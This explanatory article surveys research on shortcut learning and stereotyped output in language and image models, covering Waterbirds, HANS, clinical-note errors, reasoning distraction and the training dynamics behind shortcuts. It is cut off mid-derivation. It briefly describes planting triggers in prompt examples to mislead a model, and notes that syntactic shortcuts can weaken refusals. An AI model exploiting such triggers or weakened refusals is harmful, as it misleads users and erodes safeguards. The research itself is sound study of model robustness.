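# Shortcut learning and stereotypes in large language models and text-to-image diffusion models, and why they are hard to remove

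## What is a shortcut in a model that generates text or images?

Shortcut learning is a common failure in which a machine-learning model relies on a feature that accompanies the right answer in its training data but does not make the answer right. The model then fails on new data where the feature no longer accompanies the right answer. Researchers have studied the problem mostly in classifiers, which sort inputs into fixed categories. Large language models, which write text, and text-to-image models, which generate images from written prompts, absorb the same kind of association from huge collections of web data. Some of these associations lead to wrong answers, and others lead to stereotyped output, which ties a social group to a role, trait or setting the user did not ask for.

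### The Waterbirds example

Shortcuts are usually illustrated with Waterbirds, an image dataset that Sagawa, Koh and colleagues built for the purpose in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). They pasted birds cut from photographs onto new backgrounds and trained a classifier to separate waterbirds, such as gulls and pelicans, from landbirds. In the training images, 95% of the waterbirds had an ocean or a lake behind them and 95% of the landbirds had a forest. The rest had the opposite background, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land.

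After standard training, the network classified every training image correctly and reached 97.3% accuracy on test images. That average is misleading because Sagawa and colleagues weighted it to match the training set, where unusual combinations of bird and background are rare. Accuracy on the combination where the network did worst, called worst-group accuracy, was 60.0%, while guessing would give 50%. Computing worst-group accuracy requires group labels, which record each example's class (here, the type of bird) and its value on the misleading feature (here, the background). Examples that follow the misleading pattern are called bias-aligned, and those that go against it, such as a gull in a bamboo forest, are called bias-conflicting. Waterbirds has since become a common test for remedies.

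### Defining the shortcut

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann et al., 2024), a survey that tries to unify the field's vocabulary, uses this example to define shortcuts formally. A task $T$ maps input features, $F_{input}$, to target features, $F_{target}$. For Waterbirds, the inputs include the bird's beak, its plumage and the background, and the target is the label. A subset of the inputs, $F_{relevant}$, contains the features that solve the task in the intended way. A correlation between the target and an input feature outside $F_{relevant}$ is spurious. A shortcut occurs when a model bases its decisions on a spurious correlation.

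The word "intended" matters because the data alone cannot determine which features are spurious. If somebody wanted to sort the same pictures by habitat, the background would be relevant and the beak would be spurious. Ye and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Mirage*, instead define a spurious attribute as one that is "non-predictive" of the label. Steinmann and colleagues object that a spurious correlation can be perfect. For example, if every photograph of a waterbird carried the photographer's signature and no photograph of a landbird did, the signature would predict the label without error in that dataset, despite having nothing to do with birds.

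Researchers call correlations spurious for several reasons. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, reviewed 287 papers and found that only 12 appealed to causation, the criterion used in statistics. More often, researchers objected that a correlation fails to generalize to new data (44% of papers), is irrelevant to the task (36%), does harm (28%), or is not one a human would use (18%). The correlation in Waterbirds is irrelevant to the task and also fails to generalize. Stereotypes are a harder case because a correlation between gender and occupation can hold up well on new data and still do harm.

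Spurious correlations also differ in origin. Some are world-induced. Waterbirds spend more time near water, so even a perfectly representative set of photographs would contain the pattern. Others, like the signature, are sampling-induced, meaning they come from how people collected the data. Steinmann and colleagues list careless web scraping among the causes. Better collection can remove only the sampling-induced correlations. Social patterns often mix the two. Most nurses worldwide are women, as Bell and Wang note, so a faithful sample would be mostly female, and a web scrape may add another skew.

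### How language models learn

Training a large language model begins with pretraining. Developers feed the model an enormous amount of text, mostly from the web, and have it assign a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). They then adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The penalty for each prediction is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave that token.

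Over many predictions, this penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the frequencies in the data. Suppose that after some phrase about an engineer, the training text continues with "he" 80% of the time and "she" 20% of the time. Without other information, the best prediction is "he" with probability 0.8. Pretraining therefore rewards a model for reproducing skews in its data.

In post-training, developers train the model further on instructions with good answers, on people's preferences between answers, or on rewards for things like solving a problem correctly. This changes the target from likely text to approved answers. Users can also put worked examples in the prompt, and the model will often pick up the task from them without any change to its weights, which is called in-context learning. Steinmann and colleagues point out that next-word prediction does not specify how a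 model should arrive at its prediction. Training tends to favor whichever feature is easier to learn.

### How image generators learn

A text-to-image diffusion model learns to remove noise. Malakouti and Kovashka (2025), in *Role Bias in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, give a compact account of the procedure. Training starts from an image $x_0$ and mixes it with random noise $\epsilon$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

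As the step number $t$ rises, $\alpha_t$ falls and the picture turns into noise. A neural network receives the noisy picture, the step number and the caption, and estimates the noise. Training minimizes the squared distance between this estimate and the noise actually added. To produce a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes some of the estimated noise at each step. Most systems do this on a compressed version of the image to save computation.

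The prompt enters through a text encoder, which turns words into the numbers that guide image generation. Developers often use an encoder already trained on web data and leave it unchanged. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues, 2026) argues that if that encoder associates "doctor" mainly with men, the skew is present before the model starts generating the image. Newer "flow-matching" models use different mathematics to turn noise into a picture, but they keep the same structure of text encoder, generating network and compression.

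Most of these systems also use classifier-free guidance, which strengthens the influence of the prompt. At each step the model makes one noise estimate with the prompt and one without it, and combines them:

$$\tilde{\epsilon} = (1+w)\,\epsilon_{prompt} - w\,\epsilon_{empty}$$

When $w$ is zero, the model simply uses the estimate made with the prompt. Larger values exaggerate the difference that the prompt makes.

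The training material consists of images with captions. Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) assembled the best-known public collection, LAION-5B, from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages. They paired each image with its alt-text, the short description that a web page supplies for screen readers and search engines. They then discarded poor matches using CLIP, an OpenAI model that measures how well a text matches an image. This removed about 90% of some 50 billion images and left 5.85 billion pairs, of which 2.32 billion have English text. Schuhmann and colleagues advised against using the data in deployed systems without carefully checking the resulting models for bias.

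Versions 1.4 and 1.5 of Stable Diffusion, a widely studied image generator, were trained on the English portion of LAION-5B. After links to suspected child sexual abuse material were found in LAION-5B, its makers released a cleaned version with about 5.5 billion image-text pairs, according to *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025). The LAION datasets remain the most common open source of such pairs, according to the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026). Because the datasets are public, researchers can compare a model's images with its training data.

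### A broken rule and a copied skew

When the Waterbirds classifier labels a gull in a forest as a landbird, anyone can check the mistake, because its makers intended a particular rule and the picture has a correct label. The prompt "a photo of an engineer" has no single correct picture, since the engineer could be a man or a woman. A skew becomes visible only across many pictures, and a generator that draws mostly men may be doing exactly what its training rewarded. Bell and Wang point out that a model that draws nurses as women in uniform and chief executives as men in suits may reflect both its training data and stable facts about the world, and that critics could still rightly object that it reinforces stereotypes.

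The two problems overlap when a learned association overrides an explicit request. In *IMPLICIT-Bench*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) prompted Qwen-Image, Alibaba's image generator, for "a mover helping with relocation" and got a man. When they changed the prompt to "a woman mover helping with relocation", they still got a man in every image they sampled. The first result is at most a questionable default, but the second is an error because the prompt specified a woman.

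Dai and colleagues tested this across 1,831 scenes, each with a neutral prompt, a prompt that requests the stereotype and a prompt that requests its opposite. They generated three images per prompt and had other AI models judge them. In scenes where all three neutral images showed the stereotype, requests for the stereotype succeeded 97% of the time and requests for the opposite only 54%. When the prompt requested the opposite, 31% of the images showed the stereotype instead.

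The opposites do not seem to be inherently harder to draw. In scenes where no neutral image showed the stereotype, the two kinds of request succeeded about equally often (around 38%), and the stereotype replaced the requested attribute in only 2.8% of images. The scenes are not a random sample, since Dai and colleagues kept only those where Qwen-Image already leaned toward the stereotype. But Stable Diffusion 3, which was not used to select the scenes, showed the same pattern. Its gap between the two kinds of request grew from zero to 58.6 points as its own default got stronger.

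Associations with no social content can override a prompt in the same way. Malakouti and Kovashka found that image generators asked for a mouse chasing a cat tend to draw a cat chasing a mouse. The same models can draw a mouse chasing a boy, which is also rare, so they attribute the failure to the abundance of the reverse scene in the training data rather than to rarity alone. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar weakness in language models. A model may take Bill Gates to be Microsoft's founder even when the sentence only describes a visit to one of the company's buildings and the correct relation is "visitor".

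### Whether stereotypes are shortcuts

In their survey, Steinmann and colleagues discuss the shortcuts of language models and the stereotypes of image generators together, under the heading "Shortcuts in Generative Models". They say that traditional remedies, which change the dataset or the training procedure, are "not directly applicable to large-scale pre-trained models", but give no argument for this. They acknowledge that people may reject social biases and shortcuts for different reasons, but they consider the technical difference small and think remedies for one can therefore help with the other.

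This grouping is open to dispute. Song and colleagues, who also survey shortcuts in language models, explicitly exclude cultural and social biases. The formal definition fits stereotypes only loosely. For the prompt "a photo of an engineer", the input feature would be the occupation and the target feature would be the gender of the person in the picture. Their correlation is spurious if occupation ought to be irrelevant to gender. That position is defensible, but it rests on a judgment about how pictures ought to look, which is not in the prompt. The grouping is easier to justify when the model ignores an explicit request, as in the survey's own example of a stereotype, where image generators associate poverty with dark skin even when the user asks for something else.

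The disagreement affects how to fix a model. Fixing a shortcut means getting the model to follow its intended rule more closely, and accuracy on bias-conflicting examples can measure progress. To fix a copied skew, somebody has to decide how far the model should depart from its data.

### Three reference distributions

That decision requires a reference distribution, the proportions against which to judge a model's output. Researchers mainly use equal shares, workforce statistics or the training data. In *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023) gave Stable Diffusion neutral prompts, which name an occupation without stating gender, and used an automatic classifier to label the perceived gender of the people it drew. About 10% of the engineers were women. Whether that share is a fault, and how large a fault, depends on the reference distribution.

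| Reference distribution | Women among engineers | Verdict on a model that draws 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 50% | 40 points too low |
| Workforce statistics | Depends on country and year | Within 5 points only if women hold 5% to 15% of the jobs |
| Training images, all captions that mention an engineer | 25% | The model makes the skew worse by 15 points |
| Training images, only captions that do not state gender | 10% | The model copies the skew |

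The last two rows come from the same dataset but support opposite conclusions. Smith and colleagues rely on the 25% figure and cite this case as an example of bias amplification, in which a model's output is more skewed than its training data. Seshadri and colleagues argue that captions that don't mention gender are the fairer comparison, because the prompts don't mention it either. By that comparison, the model does not amplify the skew for engineers.

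Each reference also implies a different view of where the fault lies. In a comparison with equal shares, any link between occupation and gender counts as unwanted, even one that exists in the world. In a comparison with workforce statistics, only departures from the real-world shares count, and these can come from the sampling of the data or from the model. A comparison with the training data isolates what the model itself has added, although Seshadri and colleagues note that even a faithful copy of the data's bias may be undesirable.

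Judging a model against a reference distribution requires deciding how large a difference is acceptable. Smith and colleagues report a 2023 audit by Naik and Nushi in which only 8 of 43 occupations came within five points of US workforce figures. More occupations would have passed with a wider margin. Most of the studies Smith and colleagues survey measure the distance to a target without stating what distance is acceptable.

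## Do large language models take shortcuts?

Large language models do take shortcuts. Newer models no longer take some of the early ones, but others persist, and long written reasoning has introduced a few new failures. Researchers have looked for shortcuts using artificial sentence pairs, misleading examples planted in prompts, and real hospital notes. Artificial tests make it easier to isolate the cause of an error, while realistic ones show whether the error would matter in use.

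### Sentence pairs built to mislead

The oldest of these tests use natural language inference. A model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or leaves it open (neutral). In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that models scored well by using three crude rules that work for the most common kinds of example.

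The lexical overlap, subsequence and constituent rules all give the same wrong answer for one pair of sentences. The premise is "Unless the president saw the professor, the student waited" and the hypothesis is "The student waited". The right answer is neutral, because the student may not have waited if the president did see the professor. But the lexical overlap rule gives entailment, because every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise. The subsequence rule also gives entailment because those words form an unbroken run, and the constituent rule does because that run is a complete clause.

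McCoy and colleagues built a test set called HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) with many pairs on which these rules fail. Models trained on MultiNLI, a standard collection of inference pairs, did very poorly on HANS. These models included BERT, one of the best language models of the time. BERT needed training on the task itself, whereas today's models can attempt it from an instruction alone.

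Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, tested eight such models on Shortcut Suite, a collection that covers six types of shortcut. For each of the three HANS rules, they used 3,000 sentence pairs, half of them true entailments. For each of the other three types, they altered 3,000 ordinary MultiNLI pairs in ways that should leave the right answer unchanged. The negation set adds a trivially true phrase such as "and green is not red" to the hypothesis. The position set adds a phrase like "and red is red" five times at the start or end of one of the sentences. The style set rewrites the premise in biblical English.

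Yuan and colleagues asked each model the questions in four ways: with a plain instruction, with three worked examples, with a request to reason step by step, and with both the examples and the request. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the results are out of date, but no other test shows the basic failures so clearly.

GPT-4 did best. Given a plain instruction, it answered 85.6% of the ordinary pairs correctly. This fell to 70.0% with biblical premises, 67.4% with the repeated phrases and 54.3% with the empty negation. On the lexical overlap pairs it made almost no mistakes. Several weaker models failed on those pairs, especially after seeing worked examples:

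| Model and prompt | Ordinary pairs | Overlap pairs, entailment right | Overlap pairs, entailment wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, plain instruction | 85.6% | 96.7% | 100.0% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, plain instruction | 56.7% | 69.5% | 83.8% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, three examples | 61.7% | 93.3% | 38.7% |
| LLaMA2-Chat-70B, plain instruction | 57.7% | 66.9% | 40.7% |
| LLaMA2-Chat-70B, three examples | 57.8% | 100.0% | 3.6% |
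| ChatGLM3-6B, three examples | 35.6% | 100.0% | 0.0% |

### Shortcut, habit or confusion

A model can score low on such a test without having learned a shortcut. It might tend to answer "entailment", or it might handle the test's unusual sentences poorly.

ChatGLM3-6B seems to answer "entailment" by default. Its scores were very close to those of a program that always gives that answer, which would score 100% on the half of the overlap set where that answer is correct, 0% on the other half, and about 33% on the ordinary pairs, where the three answers are equally common.

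LLaMA2-Chat-70B, by contrast, must have varied its answers on the ordinary pairs, since it scored 57.8% there, but it answered "entailment" to nearly every pair with high word overlap. Confusion does not explain this well either, because with the same three examples the model still scored 53.7% on the pairs with repeated phrases and 50.8% on those in biblical English, which are at least as strange as anything in HANS. The drop in accuracy seems to depend on word overlap, as the shortcut account predicts.

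GPT-4's trouble with negation is harder to interpret. Yuan and colleagues found that GPT-4 answered "contradiction" more often when the empty negation was added, as we would expect if the model associated words like "not" with contradiction. But the repeated phrases, which contain no negation, also lowered GPT-4's accuracy by 18 points, compared with 31 for the negation, so much of the loss may come from the strangeness of the sentences. The answer key is also open to some doubt. The added clause is true, so the entailment holds in logic, but a careful reader might answer "neutral" because nothing in the premise is about colors. In a separate test, Yuan and colleagues added the same kind of clause to sentences from movie reviews and asked whether each sentence was positive or negative. GPT-4's accuracy fell only from 93.0% to 90.2%.

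### Model size and step-by-step reasoning

Yuan and colleagues conclude that larger models are more prone to shortcuts, both with and without worked examples. Their figures clearly support this only for prompts with examples. With examples, on overlap pairs where entailment was the wrong answer, LLaMA2-Chat scored 75.3% with 7 billion weights, 48.5% with 13 billion and 3.6% with 70 billion. With a plain instruction, the scores showed no trend with size, at 40.0%, 42.2% and 40.7%.

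The later LLaMA3 models gave mixed results with a plain instruction. The 70-billion-parameter version did much worse than the 8-billion version on misleading constituent pairs (11.1% against 40.1%), but better on misleading overlap pairs (96.8% against 89.2%).

The examples seem to be part of the problem. Yuan and colleagues drew them from MultiNLI, which resembles the data from which BERT learned its shortcuts. When they gave GPT-3.5-Turbo examples from the shortcut sets instead, its accuracy on misleading overlap pairs rose from 38.7% to 90.3%. But on the subsequence and constituent pairs, the model did slightly worse with these examples than with none.

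Step-by-step reasoning helped more on misleading pairs, but it did not improve accuracy overall. Yuan and colleagues report that it raised LLaMA2-Chat-13B's accuracy on misleading constituent pairs from 0.8% to 41.7%, but lowered its accuracy on the pairs where entailment was right from 95.9% to 53.9%. Average accuracy across the two halves fell from 48.4% to 47.8%, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing. The model answered "entailment" less often but was no better at telling the two kinds of pair apart.

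Asking GPT-4 to reason raised its accuracy on misleading constituent pairs from 80.0% to 94.0% and lowered it by less than a point on the other constituent pairs, so the improvement was real. But on misleading subsequence pairs, the same request lowered its accuracy from 73.5% to 61.3%.

A model's written reasoning sometimes shows the shortcut. Yuan and colleagues asked Gemini-Pro whether "The manager near the professor recommended the bankers" entails that the professor recommended the bankers. Gemini-Pro matched the words, justified the match by calling the two sentences "syntactically identical", and wrongly answered yes.

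### Shortcuts picked up from the prompt

A model can also pick up a shortcut from the examples in its prompt, as Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023) showed in *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*. They gave a model four labeled reviews and added a trigger, either a common word or the sentence "This is a shortcut", to the reviews with one of the labels. They then added the same trigger to test reviews whose correct label was the opposite one. A model that relies on the trigger rather than the review's content should label these test reviews incorrectly.

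OPT-13B, an open model from Meta, normally classified 96.0% of movie-review sentences correctly, but only 62.3% with the trigger sentence in place. To check that the trigger was not just making the text harder to read, Tang and colleagues added it only to the examples or only to the test reviews, which usually changed accuracy by less than five points. One contaminated example out of eight was enough to cause a large drop. A style could also act as the trigger, for instance when all the examples with one label were in Shakespearean English.

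As with the backgrounds in Waterbirds, the examples alone cannot show that the trigger is irrelevant. Only general knowledge about reviews suggests that it is, and the experiment measures how easily a few examples can outweigh that knowledge.

Tang and colleagues also report that larger models are more susceptible, which holds in several of their comparisons. On the movie sentences, the trigger sentence lowered OPT-1.3B's score by 21.8 points and OPT-13B's by 33.7. But on product reviews the order reversed, with the smaller model losing 49.8 points and the larger one 34.6. It also reversed when models had to pick out a film director's name and a planted marker pointed to an actor instead. With one type of marker, the smallest OPT model lost 15.6 points and the largest lost 6.6. The study covers only GPT-2 and OPT models, all of them very small by current standards. Together with the results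 from Shortcut Suite, it suggests that larger models are better at extracting patterns from examples, including patterns the user did not mean to put there, but it does not establish that shortcuts generally get worse with size.

### Sentence patterns that stand in for a subject

Ordinary training data contains regularities that models could use as shortcuts. Questions about geography, for instance, may tend to follow a few grammatical patterns. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) examined whether models learn to treat such patterns as a sign of the subject. In their example, a model correctly answers "France" when asked where Paris is located, but gives the same answer to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", a nonsense question with a similar grammatical structure.

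To test this in a controlled setting, Shaib and colleagues turned Wikipedia facts into 21,606 training examples. Each type of fact, such as a place's country or a book's genre, had its own sequence of parts of speech. They fine-tuned three sizes of OLMo-2, an open language model, on these examples. They then tested the models with prompts that either kept a fact type's sequence but changed the words, or put a fact of one type into another type's sequence.

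The 13-billion-parameter model completed 94% of the facts correctly in their usual pattern. Replacing key words with their opposites changed the meaning of the sentence but lowered accuracy only to 93%. Putting a fact into the usual pattern of another type of fact cut accuracy to 40%. If the model had just memorized which names go together, it would have done well in any pattern. The smaller models showed similar drops. The grammatical pattern alone was not enough, however, since filling it with random words of the right grammatical type cut the largest model's accuracy to 13%.

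Shaib and colleagues made every sentence vague, along the lines of "X is associated with Y", so that the wording would not reveal the subject. This left the grammatical pattern as one of the few clues to the intended fact, and relying on it was a sensible response to the training. The experiment shows that models can learn to use such a pattern, but it is weaker evidence that they prefer the pattern when the meaning is just as informative.

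A second test used prompts from FlanV2, a real collection of instructions for training language models. When judging the sentiment of tweets, OLMo-2-7B scored 85% on reworded "in-domain" prompts and 48% on reworded "cross-domain" prompts. GPT-4o scored 69% and 36%. Part of each gap comes from how Shaib and colleagues sorted the prompts. They counted a prompt as in-domain if the model had already answered it correctly, and as cross-domain otherwise. Close rewordings tend to get the same result as the original prompt, so some gap would be likely whatever caused the original failures.

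Shaib and colleagues also call their GPT-4o result speculative, because they could not confirm that OpenAI had trained the model on FlanV2. Llama-4-Maverick, by contrast, showed no gap on the reworded sentiment prompts. Relying on sentence patterns can lead to wrong answers, and Shaib and colleagues found that it can also weaken a model's refusals of harmful requests.

### Drug use that the notes do not mention

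The most realistic of these tests comes from medicine. In *Spurious Correlations and Beyond*, Sakib, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had language models read the social history sections of hospital notes and classify each patient's drug use as current, past, or none/unknown, based only on the note. The researchers counted how often a model reported drug use for patients who had none recorded.

Llama-3.1-70B made this error in 66% of the notes that recorded alcohol use and in 29% of those that did not. Smoking had a similar effect (61% against 30%). The task was to extract what the note contains, not to estimate the chance of drug use from drinking or smoking. A doctor might reasonably make such an estimate, because the three may well be correlated among patients, but a false record of drug use could stay in a patient's file through later care.

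Sakib and colleagues then tried several changes to the prompt. The last column below shows the difference between the two error rates, which is the best measure of the shortcut.

| Prompt for Llama-3.1-70B | Errors, alcohol use recorded | Errors, no alcohol use recorded | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction | 66.2% | 28.8% | 37.4 |
| Three examples | 48.3% | 11.7% | 36.6 |
| Up to eight examples | 45.5% | 10.8% | 34.7 |
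| Warning not to assume drug use | 40.7% | 5.4% | 35.3 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 33.8% | 6.8% | 27.0 |

Every change reduced the number of false reports. But the examples and the warning barely changed the gap, so they made the model more cautious about reporting drug use in general and did little to stop it from using alcohol as a cue. Step-by-step reasoning narrowed the gap by about ten points. Fine-tuning on the hospital notes did more, reducing the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B's error rate on notes with alcohol use from 73.1% to 32.4% and its gap from 36 points to 20. Adapting a model for medicine did not by itself prevent the error. Llama3-Med42-70B, a medical version of Llama, made it in 66.9% of notes with alcohol use even after seeing three examples.

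To test whether mentions of alcohol were causing the errors, Sakib and colleagues deleted them from the notes. Llama-3.1-70B's error rate fell from 66.2% to 55.2%, so the mentions account for only 11 of the 37 percentage points. Notes about patients who drink probably differ in other ways too. Many also mention smoking, for example, and some of the remaining errors may come from unidentified cues. Gender may also contribute, since the model made the error more often for men who drank (71%) than for women who drank (54%).

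### Reasoning models and distraction

Developers now train many models to write out long reasoning before they answer, which builds in the technique that helped most in the earlier tests. By 2024, plain word overlap no longer led GPT-4 to wrong answers. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) found that reasoning models also keep their high accuracy on standard arithmetic tests, including one that adds irrelevant details to school math problems. But researchers have mostly tested newer models on tasks other than HANS, so it is still unclear how a current model would do on the harder HANS pairs.

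Gema and colleagues looked for tasks on which models do worse when they reason for longer. In the simplest task, the prompt mentions an apple and an orange, then asks how many fruits there are, with irrelevant probabilities or snippets of computer code inserted in between. On the version with probabilities, models answered almost perfectly when they reasoned little or not at all. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90%. DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% to 30% when the prompt contained five distractions. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 was more stable.

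The evidence that longer reasoning causes these errors is stronger for Claude Opus 4 than for DeepSeek R1. Gema and colleagues studied the effect of length in two ways. In one setup, they told the model how much to reason, and Claude Opus 4 did worse when told to reason more. In the other, they collected five answers to each question and ranked them by length. DeepSeek R1's performance fell steeply only in this second setup, where the model may have reasoned longer because it had already gone wrong.

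*Lost in the Noise* (2026) applied the same ranking method to other tasks. Longer reasoning correlated with better results on two of four benchmarks when the prompt contained no distracting material, and with worse results on all four when it contained misleading material. Here too, the correlation doesn't establish cause and effect.

In another test, Gema and colleagues found models taking a shortcut rather than just getting distracted. The test used trivial questions that resemble famous puzzles. One borrows the setup of the birthday paradox, which concerns the chance that two people in a room share a birthday, but asks only how many rooms there are. Models often recognized the puzzle and tried to apply its complicated solution. This is a shortcut because a familiar setup usually calls for the familiar solution, but doesn't in these questions. Adding irrelevant material tended to improve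 o3's accuracy, apparently because it made the puzzle harder to recognize.

Reasoning can also lead a model from a good cue to a worse one. When Gema and colleagues asked models to predict students' grades from their habits, Claude Opus 4 at first relied mainly on hours of study, which had a correlation of 0.73 with grades. With more reasoning, it gave more weight to sleep and stress, which sound relevant but predicted little. Not every model did this, and Qwen3-32B improved with more reasoning. Giving the models examples of real students with their grades largely solved the problem. Examples did harm in Shortcut Suite, but they helped here, probably because they contained direct evidence of which features matter.

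### High scores from surface patterns

A test can also reward shortcuts without its makers noticing. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, 2026) examined CLadder, a program that generates yes-or-no questions about cause and effect. Each question describes which variables affect which, gives some probabilities and asks, for example, whether an action would make an outcome more likely. The program can always generate new questions, so models cannot simply memorize the answers. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5.5 answered 94.7% of the questions correctly and GPT-5.6 Sol answered 93.5%.

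Clarke and colleagues found that much simpler methods come close to this. A random forest, a standard statistical classifier, reached 87% when trained on surface features such as the length of the question, certain words and the order of the numbers. Comparing the first two probabilities is enough to answer many questions about the effect of an action. For one type of question, the correct answer depends only on whether the wording includes "not".

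The researchers then deleted information that the questions seem to require. Removing the description of what affects what lowered the accuracy of five leading models by at most 4.2 percentage points. Removing some or all of the probabilities should have reduced the models to guessing, but their accuracy stayed 11 to 21 points above chance. Small changes in wording could matter more than these deletions. GPT-5.2 always answered one question correctly, but almost always got it wrong once "hard" was deleted from "hard-working".

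Clarke and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the models saw CLadder questions in training and learned the program's patterns. Several of their results fit this poorly. If it were so, the questions whose answer depends only on "not" should be the easiest. The random forest got all of them right, but GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning got only 69.7%. Switching on reasoning also raised GPT-5.2's overall score from 76.3% to 91.7%, which suggests that the model was working something out. Clarke and colleagues also note that the story in a question often reveals the direction of the effect, so ordinary knowledge of the world could keep a model above chance after some of the deletions.

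Clarke and colleagues also tried commercial models on CounterBench, a similar test by other researchers. Every commercial model scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, where guessing gives 50%, while the random forest scored 79.1%. This is strong evidence that success on CLadder does not carry over to CounterBench. But GPT-3.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol got the same score, so the test or the prompting may also be at fault. The safest conclusion is that a high score on CLadder is not good evidence of causal reasoning.

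### Patterns that are not there

*Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (Mai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) compares nine models with people on three tasks adapted from psychology experiments, with 100 human participants per task. In the first, participants read 26 statements about members of one community and 13 about members of another, then choose a teammate from one of them. The share of good behavior is the same in both (18 of 26 and 9 of 13), so Mai and colleagues treat an even split as the unbiased result. People chose the smaller group 46% of the time, compared with 13% for GPT-5 and 12% for GPT-5.2.

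An even split is a questionable standard, however. Someone with no prior opinion has slightly more reason to trust the group with the longer, mostly good record. One common statistical rule adds one imaginary good act and one bad act to each record, which puts the estimated share of good acts at 67.9% for the larger group and 66.7% for the smaller one. A participant who must choose could therefore reasonably pick the larger group every time.

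A follow-up test largely avoids this problem. Mai and colleagues lowered the larger group's record to 16 good acts out of 24, which makes the smaller group the better choice even under that rule. The difference between the groups is slight, but GPT-5.2 still favored the larger group and chose the smaller one only 31% of the time, apparently because it had been given more examples of good acts by the larger group. When the groups were the same size and only their records differed, it usually chose the better one.

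The other two tasks show that progress has been uneven. In a choice between a large and a small company with equally good news, GPT-3.5 picked the small one 6% of the time, GPT-5 9% and GPT-5.2 43%, which is slightly closer to an even split than the human result of 40%. In the third task, people and models rated how strongly two events are connected when the evidence is unclear, such as a burst of emails from a coworker and a decision about a promotion. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 means uncertain, people gave an average of 4.3, GPT-3.5 gave 4.4 and GPT-5.2 gave 6.2.

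GPT-5.2 did use the evidence in these stories. Its rating dropped to 2.6 when the order of events counted against a connection and rose to 7.0 when records confirmed one. But it rated a suggestive coincidence almost as highly as proof. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered their average rating from about 24% above the human average to 11% above it.

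## How does training put shortcuts into language models?

Training changes a model only to the extent that the model still makes errors. An easily learned feature removes most of the errors early, so few remain to push the model toward the feature its makers intended. This can happen in any neural network, but the shortcuts differ between stages of a language model's training. Pretraining text contains names and places that often occur together, small fine-tuning sets contain stray tokens, preferred answers share surface features, and automatic checks have loopholes.

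### Why the easy feature comes first

Developers train neural networks by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the penalty. With the $-\log p$ penalty from pretraining, an example whose right answer has probability $p$ pushes on the model's output with strength $1-p$. An example therefore pushes one-fiftieth as hard when the model gives the right answer a probability of 99% as when it gives it 50%.

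Suppose a model has to choose between two labels, and a shortcut gives the right one for 95% of the training examples, as the background does in Waterbirds. The intended feature is right every time, so every example pushes toward it. Before training, $p$ is about 0.5 throughout, and the average push is 0.5. If the model learns the shortcut first, its confidence in the shortcut rises until it matches the shortcut's reliability, 95%. The bias-aligned examples now push with a strength of only 0.05. The bias-conflicting examples push with 0.95, but they make up just 5% of the data. The average push toward the intended feature becomes

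$$0.95 \times 0.05 + 0.05 \times 0.95 = 0.095,$$

which is less than a fifth of what it was. With one exception per thousand examples, it would fall to 0.4% of its original strength.

This explains why the feature that comes second is at a disadvantage, but not why the easy one comes first. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes how Shah and colleagues demonstrated the preference for the easy feature in 2020, using a dataset that joins two pictures. Each example in one class combines a handwritten 0 with a car, and each in the other combines a handwritten 1 with a truck. Either half is enough to identify the class, but every network they trained relied entirely on the digit, and replacing the vehicle did not change the answers. Larger networks and combinations of several networks behaved the same way. However, the 2026 paper reports a method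 that does get networks to use the vehicles.

### A worked case: XOR with a shortcut

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves that this happens in a small network. Each input is a list of $d$ numbers, each either 1 or −1. The label is $y = -x_1x_2$, which is 1 when the first two numbers differ and −1 when they match. This rule is called XOR (exclusive or). The third number, $x_3$, is the shortcut. It equals the label in all but a small share $\lambda$ of examples, where it has the opposite sign. The remaining numbers are noise.

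XOR is the harder rule because neither $x_1$ nor $x_2$ alone carries any information about the label. The network has to combine them, whereas $x_3$ is useful by itself. The network has two layers:

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} a_j \max(0,\, w_j \cdot x)$$

Each of the $n$ neurons computes a weighted sum of the inputs, passes it on only if it is positive, and multiplies it by an output weight $a_j$. The sign of the neurons' total output is the network's answer. All the weights start small and random.

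In a brief opening phase, each neuron's weight on $x_3$ takes the same sign as its output weight. From then on the two reinforce each other. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, each training step changes the weights by about

$$\Delta w_{shortcut} \approx \eta\,(|w_{shortcut}| + \theta), \qquad \Delta w_{XOR} \lesssim \eta\,(|w_{XOR}| + \theta/\sqrt{d}),$$

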